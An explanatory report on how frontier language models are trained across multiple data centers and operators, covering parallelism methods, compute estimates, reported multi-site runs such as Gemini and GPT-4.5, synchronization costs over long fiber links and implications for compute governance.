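# Training frontier AI models across multiple data centers and operators

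## What does it mean to train one model in several places?

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a long list of numbers, until it predicts its training data well. The largest language models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, and training one takes thousands of specialized chips weeks or months. For most of the field's history, those chips were in a single data center. Kryś, Sharma and Egan observed in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that some leading companies have now combined several data centers to train one model, and that startups have trained smaller models on chips that were on different continents and communicated at typical internet speeds.

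A training run is all the computation that produces one model, wherever it happens. The developer decides what to train and owns the result. An operator runs the machines at a site, and may be the developer or an unrelated company. In multi-site training, one developer coordinates a run across several data centers. Multi-operator training uses machines run by several independent operators. Both are possible because some parts of the computation need to exchange data far less often than others. Looking at a single training step shows which parts these are.

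### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, fragments of about four characters each. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that training produces, divides the training step into four phases. In the forward pass, tokens go through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts the next token at every position. The loss measures how far these predictions are from the real text. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, a list of how each parameter should change to reduce the loss. Because a chip's memory holds only a little text at a time, the chip works through its share in portions and adds up their gradients. The last phase, the update, applies the accumulated gradient to the parameters.

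A batch is all the text used for one update, usually one to ten million tokens. A batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was as long as about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, at about 125,000 tokens each. A run repeats the step many thousands of times, each time starting from the parameters produced by the previous update.

One chip has too little memory to train a frontier model and would take too long. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that one chip would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by present standards, on a trillion tokens. A model of 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training it needs four to ten times that much memory. The chips Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024 had 80 gigabytes each.

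Thousands of chips share the work, and they have to communicate to complete each update. The update needs the gradient of the whole batch, but each chip computes only part of it. The next step ordinarily cannot begin until the update is complete.

### Three ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, several identical copies of the model each process a different part of the batch of text. At the end of the step, the copies combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. This exchange is called synchronization.

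Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One chip holds the first few layers, the next chip holds the following few, and so on. Each chip sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next chip in the forward pass and receives gradients from it in the backward pass. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer, so chips must combine partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

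Avesani and colleagues work through all three for the same small model (128 million parameters, 12 layers) on eight chips. The table shows their figures scaled to one update on a batch of 524,288 tokens, or 16 portions of text.

| Kind of parallelism | What one chip holds | What the chips exchange | Exchanges per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model | The gradient, 256 megabytes | 1 |
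| Pipeline | A few consecutive layers | Activations and their gradients, 50 megabytes each time | 32 between each pair of neighbors |
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Activations and their gradients, 50 megabytes each time | 768 |

Distance delays every exchange between chips, so methods that need more exchanges spend more time waiting. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If the chips are 1,000 kilometers apart, each exchange takes at least 5 milliseconds, however fast the equipment at either end. Tensor parallelism would add almost four seconds of waiting to an update whose arithmetic takes these eight chips about 0.6 seconds. Data parallelism would add 5 milliseconds, plus the time to send the gradient through the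 cable.

Much of the remaining communication time can overlap with computation. The chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* in *How To Scale Your Model*, a 2025 online textbook from Google DeepMind, notes that data parallelism needs no communication in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the chips can send the gradient of one layer while they compute the gradient of the next. Tensor parallelism doesn't allow this overlap because the next operation needs the merged result.

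Pipeline parallelism is the next best option. It sends modest amounts of data, and only between neighboring stages, which is why the same chapter recommends it for slow connections. But a stage sits idle until its neighbor's activations arrive. Engineers shorten this idle time by sending many small portions of data through the pipeline in quick succession, but a long cable between two stages lengthens it.

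Data parallelism requires the copies of a model to synchronize a gradient as large as the model itself. For a model of 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every copy has 810 gigabytes to synchronize at every update. Data parallelism can therefore need enormous bandwidth (the amount of data a connection carries per second), although it copes well with high latency (the time a signal takes to arrive). Every site must also have enough chips to hold at least one full copy of the model, unless the developer divides the model between sites, which requires more frequent exchanges.

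Real runs combine the three kinds. According to *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026), the total number of chips equals the number of data-parallel copies, times the number of pipeline stages, times the number of chips that share each layer. In one phase of training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta split each copy into 16 stages with 8 chips per layer, so a copy occupied 128 chips and the 128 copies occupied 16,384. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical account, explains that each kind's placement depends on what it needs from the network. Tensor parallelism usually stays inside one server, where eight chips share very fast links. Data parallelism goes outermost because it tolerates longer delays.

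That order shows that the natural place to split a run across data centers is between copies of the model, though all 128 copies were in one data center. Google DeepMind's textbook describes the same practice at a larger scale. When a run needs more than the 8,960 chips in Google's largest tightly connected unit, engineers typically use only data parallelism between units. Epoch AI's design for a run across 23 sites also uses only data parallelism between sites, and keeps tensor and pipeline parallelism within each site.

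### Counting the computation

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six as the sum of about two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and about four for the backward pass. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so for them N is the number of active parameters.

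DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, is of this kind. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and its main phase of training used 33 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A cluster like Meta's, with 16,384 chips that each achieve 400 trillion operations per second, would need about 17 days for that computation. The computation, which excludes DeepSeek's later training stages, is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

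The formula is approximate, mainly because it ignores operations whose number grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. The error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent.

The formula 6 × N × D gives the same total whether the chips are in one building or spread across twelve countries. But if four sites had shared the DeepSeek run equally, each would have performed only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an operator who knew only about its own site would have known only that figure.

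### How many sites, and how many operators

Kryś and colleagues distinguish the number of places a training run uses from the number of independent parties that supply the machines, two things people often confuse. This distinction gives them four cases.

| | One site | Several sites |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Several parties | No example | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect and contributors) |

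The case without examples is a run in which several parties bring their machines to one building, which Kryś and colleagues treat as hypothetical. Nothing technical rules it out, and it would be easier than a run across several parties' separate sites because short cables would connect the machines. Groups seem to lack a motive for it, since those that pool their machines mostly do so because the machines are already scattered.

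Kryś and colleagues propose separate names for the two cases with several sites. They call training "distributed" when a central entity coordinates distant pools of chips, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the chips and no central entity coordinates them. The distinction is useful, but INTELLECT-1, their example of decentralised training, does not quite fit the definition. It counts as decentralised because it had many contributors, not because it lacked a central coordinator, and they concede that no training protocol is fully decentralised yet.

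Others use these terms differently. Engineers have long used "distributed training" for any run on more than one chip, which now covers every large model, and Avesani and colleagues still do. Epoch AI uses "decentralized training" for a run that a single company spreads over its own sites, which Kryś and colleagues call distributed. A headline about decentralized training may therefore refer to volunteers with a few chips each or to a single large company.

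The four cases also don't clearly cover a developer that rents chips from three cloud companies and trains one model on all of them. One party coordinates the run, so it is distributed by the definition of Kryś and colleagues, like GPT-4.5. But three independent companies operate the machines, and none of them needs to know about the others. This makes the situation very different from a company using its own buildings for anyone trying to determine the full extent of a run, so the number of operators should be counted separately from the number of developers.

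### Why split a run, and who would see it

Large companies split a training run across sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues put the demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much. When Epoch AI searched the eastern United States for gas power plants with spare capacity, the best single location offered about 800 megawatts, and reaching 10 gigawatts took 23 plants. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid took over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for one large customer who might leave. Using smaller sites in different regions eases these problems and lets a developer add capacity after a campus has run out of land or power.

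Splitting a training run across sites also has drawbacks, because long links can fail and the software grows more complicated. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to fill the largest single sites they can get before they resort to several.

Pooling projects instead start with chips that already belong to many owners. Kryś and colleagues describe the reasons for these projects as mainly "ideological", namely to keep AI development open and to prevent a few companies from controlling it. A partial precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, which gathered about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Simulating proteins requires much less communication than training a model, so this figure shows how much hardware volunteers might contribute, but not how well that hardware would train a model.

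Distributed training matters for oversight because much of the thinking about AI regulation starts from the large data center, which is easy to find, has chips that can be counted, and is affordable for only a few companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposed monitoring and enforcement mechanisms, finds that most of them assume frontier training happens in centralized, identifiable data centers, and calls the assumption "increasingly fragile". A later paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), addresses this problem.

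The assumption is that a run occupies one conspicuous building and that a single operator's logs cover the whole run. Splitting a run does not always undermine both parts. When a company trains across its own sites, the run no longer occupies one building, but the company's logs still cover all of it, and sites that draw several hundred megawatts each are still conspicuous. When independent operators share a run, each operator's logs may cover only a fraction of it. A developer could arrange this deliberately by dividing a run among cloud companies so that every part stays below a compute threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and they expect it to be hard to detect unless the cloud companies share information.

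## Which frontier models are reported to have been trained across several data centers?

Google has reported training two models across several data centers, Gemini 1.0 Ultra in a 2023 technical report and Gemini 2.5 in a 2025 one. OpenAI has said that it needed more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5. Each of these runs seems to have used machines operated by a single company, and there appears to be no public record of a frontier run split between different companies' facilities. Microsoft and others have since built or announced networks for training over much longer distances, but that doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model on one.

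Companies use different terms to describe where they trained a model. A data center is often a single building, and one campus may have several, so training in "multiple data centers" can mean training in neighboring buildings. A cluster is a group of chips that share a fast network, and a large building can hold more than one, so a run on several clusters might take place in a single building.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

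Google's Gemini Team (2023) reports in *Gemini* that it trained Ultra, the largest of Google's first three Gemini models, on a large fleet of TPUv4 chips (Google's own AI processors) "owned by Google across multiple datacenters". This description is more informative than most because it covers the chips' ownership as well as their distribution. It applies only to Ultra. For the smaller Pro model, the team says that training took a few weeks and used a fraction of Ultra's resources, but does not say where it took place.

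The chips were grouped into SuperPods of 4,096, whose connections an optical switch can rearrange in about ten seconds. Google used model parallelism, which splits one copy of the model across many chips, only within a SuperPod. Between SuperPods it used synchronous data parallelism, in which copies of the model exchange gradients at every step, so only gradients had to travel over the longer links. The team says Google's network latencies and bandwidths "are sufficient" for this but gives no figure for either.

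One program directed the whole run across every site. The copies also helped the run recover from failures. Chips fail often in a fleet this large, and the usual precaution is to save the model to storage at intervals and reload the last save after a failure. The team judged that this would waste too much time at Ultra's scale, so Google kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory and recovered from an intact one. The share of elapsed time spent on useful new steps rose from 85 to 97 percent for Google's largest job.

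None of this settles whether the data centers were close together. About a week after the launch, Google Cloud chief executive Thomas Kurian told DCD, a data-center trade publication, that Google had trained Ultra across "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". This remark, rather than the technical report, is the best evidence that Ultra was trained at more than one location. By contrast, DCD describes Google's previous flagship, PaLM-2, as a single-facility model.

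Kurian gave two reasons for spreading the work. Google could assemble a larger cluster than the space and power at one site would allow, and the run could survive a power problem at one of the sites. The second benefit depends on the system being able to drop the copies at the failed site and continue, because in synchronous training a missing copy holds up all the others. The Gemini Team describes chips on standby and fast recovery from broken machines, but not what would have happened if a whole site had failed.

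Kurian would not say how many locations Google had used. The distances between them and the total number of chips are also not public. DCD hoped the distance limits would become clearer once Google sold the same technology to its cloud customers.

### Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5

There is less evidence for Gemini 1.5, the next generation. Kryś and colleagues list it with GPT-4.5 as an example of training across several data centers, but give no further detail. Google's later account of Gemini 2.5 offers some indirect support. It describes the main advances in the Gemini Team's training software since Gemini 1.5, all of which concerned failures and faulty results. If training across several data centers had been new in 2025, the team would probably have mentioned it.

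The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports synchronous data-parallel training on multiple pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips, "distributed across multiple datacenters". Google used the same design for Gemini Ultra, but the chips are newer and the pods more than twice as large. Even two pods would have 17,920 chips, more than the 16,384 that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. The actual number may be far higher, but the team doesn't disclose it, name the sites, or say how far apart they were. The paper describes the model family as a whole, so it is unclear which models needed more than one data center.

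The team discloses much more about failures, which interrupted the run several times an hour. Before Gemini 2.5, each interruption could mean waiting ten minutes or more for healthy machines. At three interruptions an hour, such waits would have taken up half of the run. The newer system drops the failed group of chips, rearranges the rest within tens of seconds, and continues at about 97 percent of normal speed while the group recovers. Kurian's argument about resilience requires this ability, which the system has at least for failures that affect only part of the fleet.

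A subtler problem is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without an error message. That result can spread through the shared gradient to every copy of the model at every site. Google's system therefore repeated any step whose measurements looked suspicious. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of these repeats exposed a real hardware fault, or roughly one fault per 6,700 steps.

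The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. Like the 97 percent for Ultra, this figure mainly reflects time lost to failures, so it doesn't show how much the split across data centers slowed training. A step that ran slowly because some copies were far away could still count as productive time. The Gemini Team doesn't compare either run with an equivalent one in a single data center.

### How far apart are Google's sites?

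The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks the power capacity of more than 5,000 data centers. Its *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) identifies two regions where Google has large campuses close together. One straddles the border of Iowa and Nebraska. Its sites at Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles (24 kilometers) from each other, and a fourth, in Lincoln, is about 50 miles (80 kilometers) away. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the region is roughly 100 kilometers across. The other region is around Columbus, Ohio, where Google was developing three campuses.

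These distances add little delay. At 5 microseconds per kilometer, a signal takes about 0.4 milliseconds to cover the 80 kilometers to Lincoln, a small fraction of the time a training step takes. Patel and colleagues estimate that Council Bluffs and Papillion together had more than 500 megawatts of capacity in 2023, though not all of it was for AI. They expected the four Iowa and Nebraska campuses to reach about a gigawatt by 2026, and the Ohio campuses to do so by the end of 2025. They also suggested that Google could connect the two regions to train a single model.

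The analysts, though, describe only the buildings. They repeat that Google trained Ultra in several data centers, but they don't say that this run, or any other, took place at these sites. They only infer that one Council Bluffs building holds a vast number of TPUs.

They report that Google's software for dividing a training run, which they call MegaScaler, worked synchronously across the campuses of one region. If that is right, Google's statements about the early Gemini models probably refer to sites tens of kilometers apart rather than on opposite sides of the country.

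### GPT-4.5

GPT‑4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025, is the best-known case outside Google. OpenAI trained it on Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers, according to *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), so unlike at Google, the developer and the operator were different companies. The announcement does not give the number of sites.

OpenAI's engineers gave more detail about GPT-4.5's training in a conversation that the AI commentator Alan D. Thompson dates to April 11, 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, includes excerpts. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained that the model needed more compute than any one cluster had available. "We had to go to multicluster training," he said. To do this, OpenAI had to change its software, particularly how it handled the model's state, the values that a run needs to continue after an interruption.

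Reliability was also a difficulty. Tootoonchian said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what OpenAI's existing system could handle, and named fault tolerance as the first requirement for another tenfold increase in scale. Another participant expected ten million chips to work together on one AI system some day, but doubted that all its parts would need to communicate with each other.

Tootoonchian spoke only of clusters, but Kryś and colleagues classify GPT-4.5 as a run across several data centers. They may well be right, since OpenAI's announcement uses the plural "supercomputers" and OpenAI has elsewhere described synchronous jobs large enough to fill several data centers on the same electric grid. However, two clusters on one campus would fit Tootoonchian's words just as well, and OpenAI's statements include no locations or distances. The evidence that GPT-4.5 was trained at multiple sites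 is therefore weaker than the evidence for Ultra, for which a senior executive explicitly mentioned sites.

Kurian said a shortage of power was part of Google's reason for dividing the run. Tootoonchian's explanation is more general, since a cluster can be too small for many reasons besides a shortage of electricity. Both companies divided the run because they could not get enough chips in one place, and neither Kurian nor Tootoonchian presented the division as a better way to train.

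### Networks built for longer distances

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect very large campuses for giant training runs across the United States. One campus, in Wisconsin, would outgrow all of Google's Ohio sites combined. Microsoft has since built much of the infrastructure under the name Fairwater. The technology news site TechInformed reported that Microsoft brought a Fairwater site in Atlanta online in October 2025, connected it to the Wisconsin site, and had added 120,000 miles of fiber to its dedicated AI network within a year. The two sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to *Microsoft Unveils Its Most Ambitious AI Infrastructure Yet* (Priyadarshini, 2025). That is 14 times the distance between Google's Lincoln site and its other sites in Nebraska and Iowa, and a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover it.

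Microsoft calls the result an "AI superfactory" and describes its use in two ways. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft general manager Alistair Speirs speaks of "a network of sites supporting that one job", which suggests that copies of one model train at both sites and keep synchronizing. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) instead describes training as having changed from one monolithic job into a range of workloads, which the network lets Microsoft assign to whichever site has free chips.

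The difference matters because some of these workloads need very little communication. In synthetic data generation, one model writes text for training another, so a site in Atlanta could produce the text and send it to Wisconsin whenever it was ready. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training then strengthens whatever led to good scores. One site could produce the attempts while another computed the updates, and the connection would have to carry finished attempts one way and updated parameters the other. Several sites would help make one model in either arrangement, but distant copies of the model, unlike Google's, would not have to exchange gradients at every step. Microsoft's descriptions are general enough to fit all of these possibilities.

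They also don't name a model that came out of the linked sites. TechInformed lists the network's users as OpenAI, Microsoft's own superintelligence team and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which shows who can use it but not how. The early announcements also call for caution because Microsoft presented the sites as a working whole in November 2025 but didn't finish its first data center at the Wisconsin campus until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). A training run could hardly have used the full capacity of both sites before then.

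Microsoft owns a network that connects several data centers, but it trained MAI-Base-1, a base model of its own, on 8,192 chips at a single site.

Google Cloud describes its Virgo network, which connects AI chips inside a data center, as able to expand across several of them. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Google and the equipment makers Cisco and Marvell were all working on networks between regions, known in the industry as "scale-across" networking, because clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centers. Companies probably wouldn't spend so much on these networks unless they intended to use them, but this doesn't identify any model trained across sites. NVIDIA's two-site experiment and Google's test with a 12-billion-parameter model were completed, but both were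 well short of a frontier run.

### Claude, Grok and the rest

It is unclear whether most other leading models were trained at more than one site. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was already carrying out plans to move from one site to several campuses, but they named no Claude model trained this way. xAI trained Grok 3 at one site, but that is little evidence of how it trained later Grok models. It is also unclear how many sites were used for Meta's Muse models, the leading Chinese models, and the GPT and Gemini generations after GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5.

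The uncertainty is partly due to commercial secrecy. Patel and colleagues say that companies have effectively stopped publishing their methods for keeping large runs going through failures, and that OpenAI and others are vague about such problems even with their hardware suppliers. The developers of Gemini and GPT-4.5 have said that they trained those models across multiple sites, but other developers may have done the same without disclosing it.

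### Who operated the sites?

| Training run | Developer | Operator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | Google | The Gemini Team states that Google owned the chips |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | Probably Google | Inference from Google's other runs |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | Probably Google | The chips were Google's; the team doesn't say whose buildings held them |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Microsoft | OpenAI names Microsoft's Azure supercomputers |

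There is no sign in any of these cases that a second company operated part of the run. The GPT-4.5 entry is slightly less certain than it looks, because a cloud company can obtain capacity from others. Patel and colleagues report that by 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI were working with Oracle, Crusoe, CoreWeave, QTS and Compass, among others, to expand their computing capacity. Some such firms rent out chips they run themselves, which makes them operators, while others only provide the building. OpenAI didn't discuss such arrangements in its announcement, but nothing there or in Tootoonchian's remarks suggests that GPT-4.5 involved them.

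Contracts with several cloud companies are not evidence that a developer split a training run between them. DCD noted in 2023 that Anthropic used both Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, after both companies had invested in it. But a developer with two suppliers can train a different model with each, or train with one and serve its users from the other. Showing that a run was split would require evidence that both suppliers' machines were used to train the same model.

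The known runs stayed within company boundaries because synchronous training needs fast private connections between sites, and the large cloud companies mostly build these for themselves. Patel and colleagues say that these companies prefer to work directly with equipment makers and construction firms instead of buying service from telecom providers. The copies of Gemini communicated over Google's network, and the Fairwater sites communicate over Microsoft's. A developer that wanted to keep copies of a model synchronized across two rival clouds would have to arrange a connection of similar quality between them and persuade both to cooperate when something failed.

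These obstacles are practical and could weaken. Most American cities have plenty of unused fiber, according to Patel and colleagues. As developers rent from more suppliers, the largest block of chips they can assemble may belong to more than one company. OpenAI used several clusters because no single one was big enough, and that reason would also apply to clusters with different operators.

Two companies could also share a training run without a fast connection between them if the developer did the main phase of training with one provider, then moved the model to the other for reinforcement learning. The developer would have to transfer the parameters only once. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in less than half an hour.

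## How can distant data centers update one model at every step?

Developers mostly train large language models synchronously, as Google did when it trained Gemini across several data centers. At every step, copies of the model combine their gradients into the same update that a single large cluster would have made, so splitting the run should not change the resulting model. Splitting does slow training, and the slowdown depends on how long the sites take to combine their gradients relative to computing them.

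### Combining the gradients

Each site processes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a campus with 75,000 chips would process about three quarters as much text as one with 100,000, so both would finish at about the same time. The sites then need the weighted average of their gradients.

Engineers call the operation that produces this average an all-reduce. Each site starts with its own list of numbers, and all sites end with the same combined list. Connecting the sites in a ring spreads the traffic evenly because each site exchanges data only with its two neighbors. If one of 23 sites acted as a central hub instead, it would have to take in 22 gradients at once.

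Suppose that five sites, A to E, form a ring, and that each cuts its gradient into five equal parts. Site C adds up one of these parts across all five sites. A sends its values for that part to B, and E sends its values to D. B and D add their own values and pass the subtotals to C, which adds its own to get the total. C sends the total back to B and D, which pass it on to A and E. After these four rounds, every site has the total for that part. Meanwhile, the other four sites have each added up and shared one of the other parts in the same way.

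Epoch AI uses this two-way ring in its calculations. With M sites, it takes M − 1 rounds, and each link carries (M − 1)/M of the gradient in each direction, which is always less than one full gradient. But adding sites usually makes the ring longer, and the data has to travel almost all the way around it.

Synchronous training can go only as fast as its slowest part. According to Patel and colleagues, if a single chip runs 10 percent slower than the others, the whole run slows by 10 percent. They describe a run at the Chinese company ByteDance in which chips became slightly slower one after another, until the run was using 30 percent of its theoretical computing power instead of 40. Engineers had to remove the slow chips and restart from a saved copy. A slow cable between two sites would hold up a run in the same way.

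### Bandwidth, distance and batch time

The time needed to send a message has two parts, which Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, write as a sum:

transfer time = message size / bandwidth + distance / signal speed

The time needed to send one large message between data centers depends much more on bandwidth than on distance. An 810-gigabyte gradient, from a model with 405 billion parameters, is about 6.5 terabits. StorageReview describes a link completed in 2026 that joins two AI sites 83 kilometers apart at 111.2 terabits per second. Sending the gradient over this link would take about 58 milliseconds, plus 0.4 milliseconds for the distance. If the link were 1,000 kilometers long, the total would rise only to about 63 milliseconds. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection, sending the gradient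 would take almost 11 minutes.

Whether 63 milliseconds is a lot depends on how long the chips spend on each batch. The earlier formula for training compute also gives this time:

batch time = 6 × N × b / F

Here N is the number of active parameters, b the number of tokens in the batch and F the operations per second that all the chips achieve combined. Doubling the number of chips halves the time needed to process a batch but doesn't shorten the exchange between sites, so communication takes up a larger share of the run. The developer can compensate with larger batches, but only up to the critical batch size, beyond which more text barely improves the update.

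Doubling a model's parameters doubles both the size of the gradient and the amount of arithmetic, so the ratio between them stays the same. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to split across data centers because the gradient covers all their parameters, while the arithmetic for each token involves only the active ones.

### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Electricity is the main reason to accept these complications. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that clusters could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continued, which is more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce. The highest-capacity American transmission lines carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Smaller loads can use existing capacity, because utilities build for rare peaks in demand. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new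 data centers if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. A training run split across sites can accommodate such cuts, because a site that has to save power can temporarily take a smaller share of the batch.

To find out whether such a run was feasible, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical one. It would use data centers next to the 23 gas power plants Epoch AI had found in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The data centers would hold about 3.7 million chips in total. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and train on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training would require about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times the compute used for Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated was the largest run at the time.

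| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days / 1.8 million updates | 4.8 seconds |
| Time allowed for synchronization | 5 percent of about 5 seconds | 250 milliseconds |
| Delay in the fiber | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 milliseconds |
| Time to send the gradient | 72 trillion × 16 bits / 6 petabits per second | 190 milliseconds |

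Synchronization would take about 220 milliseconds, which is within the limit. The switches at each site add only 28 microseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The delay would probably be shorter, because part of the exchange could overlap with computation.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from published work on critical batch sizes, while DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used batches of at most 63 million. The same cluster would finish a batch of that size in about 270 milliseconds, so a 220-millisecond exchange would nearly double the length of the run unless most of the exchange overlapped with computation.

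The links would also need far more capacity than those companies have been building. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and 54 times that of the link StorageReview describes. In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought 5 petabits per second was realistic in the near future between campuses in one region, but only 1 petabit per second between regions. At 1 petabit per second, Epoch AI's gradient would take 1.15 seconds to send, almost a quarter of the batch time. Much of it could still be sent during the backward pass, which would last about 3 seconds.

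Cost is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that underground installation costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the roughly 120 pairs of fiber another $6,700, or $290 million for the whole route. Switches add $120 million, bringing the total to $410 million. That is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to construct the data centers, excluding chips. Even if the network cost ten times as much, it would add less than 5 percent. Because installation is most of the cost, laying 1,000 pairs of fiber costs only slightly more than laying 200, as Patel and colleagues point out.

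These calculations assume that one developer coordinates all 23 sites and has the fiber to itself. Epoch AI also assumes that the whole cluster does pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. It calls this the worst case, because a real developer would use much of the computing power for reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which are easier to divide among sites. However, Epoch AI concedes that these power plants would probably not have that much capacity available.

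Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus, partly because splitting training across sites causes extra failures and requires more complicated software. A developer with many sites also has to deal with different permitting rules, find skilled workers in each place and get permission to lay cable across state lines. A single campus is also a safer investment, because it can run any training method that distant sites can, and future methods might need more communication than distant sites can handle. Epoch AI gives the example of a Wyoming campus that the data center company Crusoe designed to grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer splitting only above about 10 gigawatts, with individual sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

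### Tests between real sites

NVIDIA tried synchronous training over a long distance in 2025. It first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in an Oracle data center in Chicago. It then repeated the training with half of the chips in Chicago and half in another Oracle data center in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The split run was over 96 percent as fast as the single-site run. Its chips achieved 49 percent of their theoretical computing power, compared with 51 percent at the single site.

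NVIDIA's software used a hierarchical all-reduce to limit traffic on the long link. The chips at each site first combined their gradients, so each chip held the site's total for one small part. The two sites then exchanged these totals, and each site distributed the results among its own chips. A gradient therefore crosses the long link only once in each direction, however many copies of the model each site holds. The software also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

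A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the two sites and back, about twice as long as it would take over 1,000 kilometers of straight fiber. Cables rarely follow the shortest route, and equipment along the way adds delay. If the fiber delay in Epoch AI's design also doubled, synchronization would take about 240 milliseconds, just within the limit.

The experiment is good evidence that distance alone need not ruin synchronous training. But it was a small test by NVIDIA, which sells both the chips and the networking equipment. Epoch AI's cluster would have over a thousand times as many chips. NVIDIA also did not report the link's capacity or the batch size, so it is hard to tell how much larger a run the setup could have handled.

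Meta has trained across buildings at a much larger scale. *ScaleAcross Explorer*, a study by Meta and Harvard (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), reports that Meta used more than 100,000 chips in several data center buildings for Llama 4, its 2025 model family, and has since run other jobs of this size. Meta used data parallelism between buildings and kept the other kinds of parallelism inside them. Only 11.3 percent of the traffic crossed between buildings.

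These buildings were close together. In 99 percent of cases, data took no more than 85 microseconds to get from one building to another, enough time to travel through at most about 17 kilometers of cable. Li and colleagues report high utilization but don't compare the run with one in a single building. Meta has therefore shown that the method works with 100,000 chips, and NVIDIA has shown that it works over 1,000 kilometers, but neither company has shown both at once.

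Li and colleagues simulated a job with 100,000 chips over longer distances. When they raised the delay on each link from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 kilometers of fiber, each training step took 7 percent longer. When the network also lost 0.02 percent of its packets, the same increase in delay made each step 30 percent longer, because the chips had to wait for lost packets to be resent. Meta loses packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within buildings. Epoch AI expected about one retransmission per synchronization, but its estimate covers errors in the fiber, not packets that congested switches drop.

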